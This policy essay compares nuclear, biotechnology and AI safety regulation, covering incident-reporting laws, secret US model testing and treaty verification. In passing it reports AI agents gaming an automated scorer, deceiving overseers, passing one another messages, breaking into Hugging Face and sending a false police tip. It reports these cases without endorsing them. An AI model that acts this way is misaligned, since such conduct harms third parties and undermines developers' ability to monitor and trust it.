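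These figures are certainly undercounts. American laboratories account for 238 of the 309 infections and Chinese ones for 11, which probably reflects differences in publishing more than differences in safety. The reviewers searched in only three languages and excluded reports with too little detail. They also excluded exposures that didn't lead to infection, so the review has no near misses. People with mild symptoms may never see a doctor, which makes their infections even less likely to appear in a journal.

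An older survey shows how many more infections researchers can find when they ask laboratories directly. Blacksell and colleagues recount that two researchers contacted about 5,000 American laboratories for a study published in 1951 and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Laboratories were more dangerous then, partly because staff sucked up samples by mouth, but the survey could also find infections that nobody had written a paper about.

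*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many. Three extra years can hardly explain that, so a wider search probably accounts for most of the increase. Neither review can show whether laboratories are getting safer, because nobody knows how many people worked with each organism or for how long.

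### What AI companies have to report

Of the three American states with frontier AI reporting laws, only California has one in force.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
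| Illinois's law, from January 2027 | Much the same | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers read the Illinois dates differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law takes effect in January 2027, and that the audits and some other duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that start in 2028.

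The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code, they have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Of the four, this is the closest to the nuclear arrangement of a quick call and a full explanation later.

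The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its four kinds of incident narrowly:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
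- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody in July and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The fourth definition comes closest to covering the incident, because some of the agents tried to fool the automated scorer. However, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The first definition has an even stranger gap, because the law would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody got hurt.

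The European rules worked better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige the developer to share what it learned with its competitors.

In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess California's law a year after it passed. They explain that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage their own risks and giving officials the means to check. They defend this as a first step but conclude that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

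A law that missed the most informative AI accident of its first year is working poorly by the Carnegie team's own standard. Outsiders can't yet see what it did catch, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion to find out who was breaking it.

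California may widen the definitions. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The resulting November recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

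### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

The harm was slight, and no state law would have required a report. But the case shows why a short reporting deadline may achieve little. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and another 15 to report it, the authorities learn of it after 75 days. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would only reduce that to 63 days.

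The NRC's telephone deadlines for events such as unplanned shutdowns start when the event happens, so an operator gains no time by failing to notice it. This is fair because a reactor shutdown sets off alarms in a staffed control room. The AI deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has less to report. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January but came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted a search.

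In August OpenAI itself proposed a remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but does not fit the false tip.

A reporting duty on developers also can't cover models that anyone may download, because nobody running such a model has to tell its developer what happened. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider a demonstration in June more worrying than the July break-in. University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a self-spreading program, or worm, that changed its strategy as it moved from one computer to the next. Matias and Zhang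 therefore want incident reporting that doesn't depend on developers.

### When nothing goes wrong

Between May and July, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another messages, and at one point advised that the test could continue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called getting used to such things "the normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Engineers had seen hot gas erode these seals on earlier flights. Each shuttle that returned safely made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

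Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are set up to drift in the same way. They describe four mechanisms: pressure to ship, false reassurance from past success, an organisation that keeps bad news from the people who could act on it, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They find these mechanisms in the Challenger accident, Three Mile Island, where operators had come to handle small faults informally, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they find all four in AI companies. On their account, this drift can happen without anyone breaking a rule or acting in bad faith, so adding rules won't be enough. They want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship it.

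The argument fits what happened at OpenAI quite well, but the evidence for it is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they have no comparison group of organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster. If all the organisations that had disasters showed the four mechanisms, but so did 90% of those that didn't, finding the mechanisms in an AI company would multiply the odds of disaster by only

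1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry it examined. That finding makes drift in AI seem more likely, but it also suggests that most organisations that drift don't have a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof".

It also says that treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety is logically invalid, which goes a bit too far. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and that was some evidence of safety. But by the 3/*n* rule, the record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, so it was far too weak to justify ignoring damaged seals.

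Barkett and colleagues suggest a useful test of whether a company is learning or drifting. A company that is learning should change its safety policy when it finds out something new about risk, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy when competitors move. By this test, Anthropic was learning when it separated a model's abilities from its protections in its policy. Its decision to drop the promise to hold models back, partly because rivals would carry on anyway, looks more like drift.

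### What counts as a near miss in AI?

People disagree about what counts as a near miss, even in the best-known cases. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in a database of lessons for engineers, classifies Three Mile Island as a near miss because nobody was killed or injured, though it puts the cost at $973 million.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused real-world harm but didn't. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. This definition is too broad, because even one wrong password guess by an agent could in principle have led to serious harm. A company running tens of thousands of agents would have to file reports constantly.

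Nuclear analysts decide what counts as a near miss by estimating the probability of core damage given what failed. AI developers have no equivalent estimate, but they could ask which protections have been lost, which is the idea behind level 3 of the nuclear scale. Any failure of a protection that the developer's safety case relies on would then count as a near miss, whether or not harm followed. OpenAI's incident of 20 September would count twice, because the network barrier and the automatic stop both failed. An agent's attempt to bypass a protection would not count if the protection held and the agent gave up, though the developer could report the number of such attempts each year.

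This definition also has a weakness. A developer that claims few protections would have few failures to report, so someone else would need to approve its list of protections.

Such reports would be most useful to other developers. One testing company's faulty setup let several developers' models attack real websites, and an early warning from any one developer could have spared the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the leading companies have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities, but found it unclear how they use the agreement. Being able to share warnings does not ensure that companies will do so, as Babcock & Wilcox could have warned its customers at any time and did not.

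### Does liability discourage disclosure?

Fear of lawsuits probably discourages AI companies from writing frank reports, though less for near misses than for accidents. If a company injures someone through carelessness, a report that its staff saw the warning signs gives the victim's lawyer the evidence they need. If nobody was harmed, there is usually nothing to sue over, but the report still shows what the company knew, which could be costly in court if the same fault later hurts someone.

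Fines for silence don't outweigh this. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. Suppose the state would find out about a hidden incident with probability *q*, and disclosing it would cost the company *D* in lawsuits and lost customers. The fine alone makes disclosure worthwhile only if

*q* × $1 million > *D*.

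Since *q* can't exceed 1, a company that expects disclosure to cost more than $1 million would save money by keeping quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless published long accounts of their failures in 2026. Those failures had outside victims who might have disclosed them first, as Hugging Face did, but a near miss inside a company has no outside victim to report it.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish people for what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for AI developers, and GovAI suggests a trial. American aviation has had a version since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days to NASA's confidential reporting system usually avoids a penalty, but the promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could keep a near-miss report out of court while leaving victims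 free to sue over any harm and to gather their own evidence.

Nuclear operators accept liability without fault in return for a cap on how much they owe. Similar liability for AI companies would help the industry learn from accidents, because a company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose by admitting carelessness.

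## Did strict rules make these technologies safer, or only scarcer?

Licences, inspections and accident reports cost money. Critics of nuclear regulation think regulators made reactors so expensive that electricity companies burned coal instead, and that the smoke killed far more people than the reactors would have. Regulators can also fail by being too lenient, when they grow too close to the industry they oversee. The rules for recombinant DNA have a better reputation because NIH made them strict at first and loosened them as evidence came in. The American government is now making the same choices about AI, many of them in secret.

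### Deaths from the alternatives

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes deaths linked to Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Fukushima evacuation. Some estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths are much higher than hers, but they don't change the ranking. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even if nuclear accidents had killed 20,000 people, the rate would be 0.2 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a hundredth of coal's.

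A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one saves about

8 × 25 = 200 lives a year.

Suppose looser rules would have let a company build that reactor, but at a higher risk of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Coal would be safer only if the reactor had such an accident more than once every 50 years. If the reactor replaced gas, the threshold would be about once every 400 years. Worldwide, severe core damage has occurred about once per 4,000 reactor-years, and most of those accidents killed far fewer than 10,000 people.

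Closing reactors can also kill people by raising the price of electricity. Japan shut its remaining reactors after Fukushima and had to import more fuel. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people heated their homes less as prices rose, and that at least 1,280 died as a result between 2011 and 2014.

The coal comparison is a good argument against closing safe reactors, but a weaker one against any particular safety rule. Nuclear power's low death rate comes mostly from reactors that operated under strict regulation, so we can't infer from it how safe they would have been without that regulation. The death rate also leaves out harms such as the mass evacuation at Fukushima.

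### Why reactors became so expensive

In 1981 the energy analyst Charles Komanoff compared American nuclear and coal plants completed between 1971 and 1978. The cost per kilowatt, after inflation, rose by 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety standards. Regulators often changed these while a plant was under construction, so workers had to tear out finished pipes and start again. Delay is expensive even when it buys no safety. If a company has already spent $3 billion and pays 10% interest, opening five years late adds

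$3 billion × (1.1⁵ − 1) ≈ $1.8 billion.

Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose sharply. American companies began cancelling reactor orders well before Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the cost of building nuclear reactors in seven countries. Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. Safety rules therefore don't have to make costs rise sharply. But South Korea is an imperfect model, because investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

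An MIT team led by Philip Eash-Gates and Jessika Trancik traced 72% of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. Some of those engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy the regulator, so regulation could account for part of that 72%.

The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, received their licence in 2012 after about four years of review. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The builders had started with unfinished designs, and their main contractor went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation probably explains a large part of the cost increases of the 1970s, but a faster licence would not have prevented Vogtle's construction delays and cost overrun.

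### The overhaul of the NRC

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which puts most of the blame for the shortage of new reactors on the NRC. Its case, as summarised in POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, is that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order also suggests that the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, profited from slow reviews. It gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations and told it to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. The NRC must now decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. If it misses a deadline, the fees it can recover are capped, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and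 Reform Workload Intensify*.

The order also challenges two principles of radiation protection: the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, however small, and the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney argue that together these principles give regulators no point at which to stop requiring more precautions, because if nuclear power becomes cheaper, companies can afford more of them and regulators will call those reasonable too.

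In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an optional new route to a reactor licence. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that Part 53 leaves out the "as low as reasonably achievable" wording, though the NRC says its general radiation rules, which have long contained the same principle, are sufficient. Part 53 also makes probabilistic risk assessment central to decisions about equipment, security and emergency planning. This lets engineers spend money where it reduces risk most, but a new type of reactor lacks decades of pump and valve records to use in the calculation.

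Other changes came quickly. The NRC approved the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, in Wyoming, and renewed one plant's licence in under a year. Developers can now reuse data from military and Department of Energy test reactors, though ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* says they must identify every difference that could affect safety. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings where opponents contest a licence. The NRC also proposed limiting who could represent those opponents without a lawyer, but dropped the idea, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

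The largest change is still a proposal, which runs to 553 pages and covers everything from choosing a site to closing a plant. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, slightly later than the order allowed.

The NRC is doing all this with fewer experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts. A quick review can still be careful, but that depends on having reviewers who know what to check.

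It will take a long time to learn from accidents whether the changes made reactors less safe. Suppose each of the country's 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The chance of ten years without core damage would be about 91%, and still about 83% if the risk doubled. The NRC will have to monitor reports of near misses instead, which also requires experienced staff.

### Regulators who needed the industry to succeed

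The Atomic Energy Commission shows what can happen when an agency's success depends on the technology it regulates. In 1965 scientists updating an accident study for the commission calculated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. The commission was trying to persuade the country to build such reactors, and it kept the results from the public until 1973.

In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety specialist at the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended that the agency stop approving a type of small reactor containment that used a pool of water to condense steam. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive, but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". The commission kept approving the design, and Hendrie later chaired its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima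 had containments of this type.

Congress separated the commission's regulatory and promotional roles in 1974, but Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Staff moved between regulation and promotion during their careers.

In July 2012 a commission of inquiry appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the ground at the plant could cut off all its power, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. The regulators had also learned of American measures, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, for keeping a reactor cool after a large part of the plant is lost, but never passed them on to TEPCO. In 1993 another government safety body had asked the electricity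 companies to draft the reasons a long blackout needn't be considered.

The inquiry found that Japan's regulators knew less than the companies and so depended on them. Their leniency didn't help the industry. By May 2012 none of the country's reactors was running, and from 2013 it again had none running for almost two years.

### How the rules on recombinant DNA loosened

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Nobody knew whether this could happen. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium.

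About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under protections that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. They also proposed a second kind of barrier, using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 required riskier work to use weakened strains in which no more than one cell in 100 million could survive and keep the new DNA under natural conditions.

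Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, produced the first approved strain. It needed a chemical that the human gut doesn't supply, and bile killed it. It also grew slowly and was awkward to use, so scientists had a reason to find out whether they needed it.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at NIH then tested the original fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and infects them even in tiny doses, and put its complete DNA into *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice became infected. Some forms of the purified DNA did infect mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. The team published the results in 1979. Critics, including the biologist Barbara Rosenberg, argued that the infections from purified DNA showed a new route that deserved more concern.

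One virus in one kind of bacterium couldn't settle the question for every organism, but other evidence supported the same conclusion. Specialists in gut infections had concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically become an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to work in a bacterium. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments with the standard strain needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice.

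This worked partly because the scientists could stop. There were few of them, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The feared accident was also specific enough that researchers could test it on mice, and their results remained valid because *E. coli*, unlike AI systems, doesn't become much more capable every few months.

Critics say the organisers got agreement by leaving out the hardest subjects. They set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and almost the only non-scientists they invited were lawyers and journalists. The historian Susan Wright argues that pressure from scientists and commercial competition also drove the later relaxations, which seems likely because biotechnology companies were growing quickly by then. But the polyoma results were public, so people who distrusted NIH's motives could examine its evidence.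 In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research until a panel of residents had studied it. The panel let it go ahead with extra precautions.

### The secret tests for AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a testing programme for AI models that are especially good at hacking. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies write classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, but industry figures lobbied against it. The order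 rules out using the programme as the basis for a compulsory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, at the administration's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers.

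Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House, responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme had in practice become a compulsory licence. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get one. Because there was no standard, he expected officials to refuse every request for a general release. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, so each week of delay is expensive. They also can't learn which of their protections work until many people use the model. Ball considers the government's security concerns legitimate, and raised them himself when he worked at the White House. The essay includes a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, though companies under review have an interest in this argument.

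He was wrong to predict constant refusals. Anthropic restored public access to its Claude Fable 5 model at the end of June, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. His complaint that the requirements were unknown has held up better. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the White House's August framework is unpublished even though only the tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* adds that other companies may not volunteer because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy favours the big companies.

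The administration says security tests can contain classified information. A spokesperson told TechRadar that officials would not necessarily publish unclassified material either (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for details that could help attackers, but not for the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Nuclear security already works roughly this way, since a plant's operator knows the secret design basis threat and anyone can read the rest of the licensing rules.

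The programme also has some of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. One Semafor columnist thinks the real purpose of the guidelines is to give the government a head start on such abilities. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian unit that had been testing models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

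The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the AI testing framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to hand over key documents.

The White House has been more open about a separate accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board reviews, but has no formal means of enforcement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month.

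### Evidence for changing the rules

Rules should become stricter when a hazard proves greater than the rule-makers assumed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided such evidence in December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's earlier prediction shows that it did not expect this result.

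The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran without their usual protections against being used for hacking. The result is therefore a good reason to tighten security around the weights and during internal testing. To justify stricter limits on public release, testers would also need to show that users can get around the protections on the public version.

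Loosening a rule calls for a test like the polyoma experiment. To test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, researchers could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then set both groups a harmless task that needs the same skills. If the groups did equally well, developers could relax filters that also block students and doctors. The researchers should publish beforehand what difference between the groups would count as dangerous, so that neither the developer nor the government can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

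A limited release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 300 trusted partners use a model for a month and none misuses it. By the 3/*n* rule, this is compatible with up to 1% of such users misusing it each month. If a million similar customers then got the model, up to 10,000 of them could misuse it each month. The real customers would also include people the government would never have chosen as partners.

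Any relaxation of the rules for AI should expire when a new model or new tools make the test result out of date. Officials should also count the harm their restrictions cause, which nuclear regulators rarely did for the coal that companies burned instead. Delaying a model that finds software flaws by 30 days prevents criminals from using it in attacks during that time, but it also leaves in place flaws that hospitals and banks could have repaired. Officials could estimate both effects from the flaws that trusted partners find during the review, and publish the totals after the repairs without revealing any test questions.

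## Can international controls on nuclear material and pathogens be copied for AI?

American rules can delay an American model but have little control over one that a Chinese company trains and uses in China. A government that worries about a rival's models needs an agreement with that rival and a way to verify compliance. Nearly every state has joined a treaty on nuclear weapons and another on biological weapons, but only the nuclear treaty has inspectors. Much of this difference comes from the materials themselves, and AI has something in common with both nuclear material and pathogens.

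### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, focus on uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) explains that getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also radioactive and fairly rare, which makes them easier to track.

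Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare how much of this material they have and where it is. Inspectors then work out whether any has gone:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes how inspectors count fuel rods and containers to see whether any are missing, then weigh some and measure their radiation in case someone has removed part of the contents. They choose which ones to measure at random. If a state has tampered with a tenth of the containers in a large store, checking 22 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, because 0.9²² ≈ 0.1.

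After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it, and leave a camera running nearby. If neither the seal nor the recording shows signs of tampering at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. This helps about 275 inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA.

Inspectors must be able to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which needs far more processing. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon.

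The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Even the present quantity is hard to detect at some plants. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

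### The programme next door

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it built a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The inspectors' job was to confirm what Iraq had declared, and they had almost no means of finding anything else. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The inspection system's negotiators left this gap knowingly. According to the experts Baker cites, they assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most states couldn't build a complete fuel industry alone, and that no government would let inspectors move around freely.

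In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to sign. States that sign must declare more, including their uranium mines and the factories that make their centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location in the country, and can wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect stray uranium particles. By 2021, 132 states had the protocol in force alongside their ordinary agreements, though the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material.

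Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has hardly faced a serious test. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Finding a violation doesn't stop it either. The first inspections in North Korea showed that the government had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

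### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on how to verify compliance. The "significant quantity" threshold used for nuclear material would make little sense for anthrax, because bacteria multiply. With enough food, one bacterium that divides every half-hour becomes about a trillion in 20 hours. A state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it afterward from a frozen vial.

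The equipment is no easier to judge, because the steel tanks that grow bacteria for a weapon also grow them for vaccines, and defensive research requires scientists to handle the same organisms an attacker would use. The Soviet Union exploited this after it joined the convention, running much of its large weapons programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

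Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The first objection is strong, for the reasons above. The second is weaker, because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had already been visiting ordinary chemical factories for several years, with rules to protect commercial secrets.

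As part of efforts to revive verification, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group ran out of time in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a monitoring project by the analyst Richard Guthrie. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the text by the end of August. Their last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and NTI expects the group's recommendations to go to a review conference in 2027 (*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*).

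The percentage is a bit misleading, because the group works by consensus, so any member can still reject the whole text. In August the United States questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding. In September Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, Interfax reports. But Russia and Iran had already objected to parts of the group's draft. Even if every member agrees in December, the draft would only create another group to discuss verification.

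### Chips can be counted, weights can't

AI depends on chips that resemble plutonium in some ways and on model weights that behave more like anthrax.

| | Plutonium | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a stock | By weight and radiation | Nearly meaningless | By counting | Nearly meaningless |
| Getting more | Needs a reactor and a chemical plant | Needs food and a warm tank | Needs a few specialised suppliers | Needs a hard drive |
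| Ordinary uses | Few | Many | Many | Many |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted without measurement error. Also, few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory.

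Plutonium can stay under seal in storage for years, but AI chips are bought to be used. An inspector who finds every chip in its place still doesn't know whether the chips are forecasting the weather or training a model to attack power grids.

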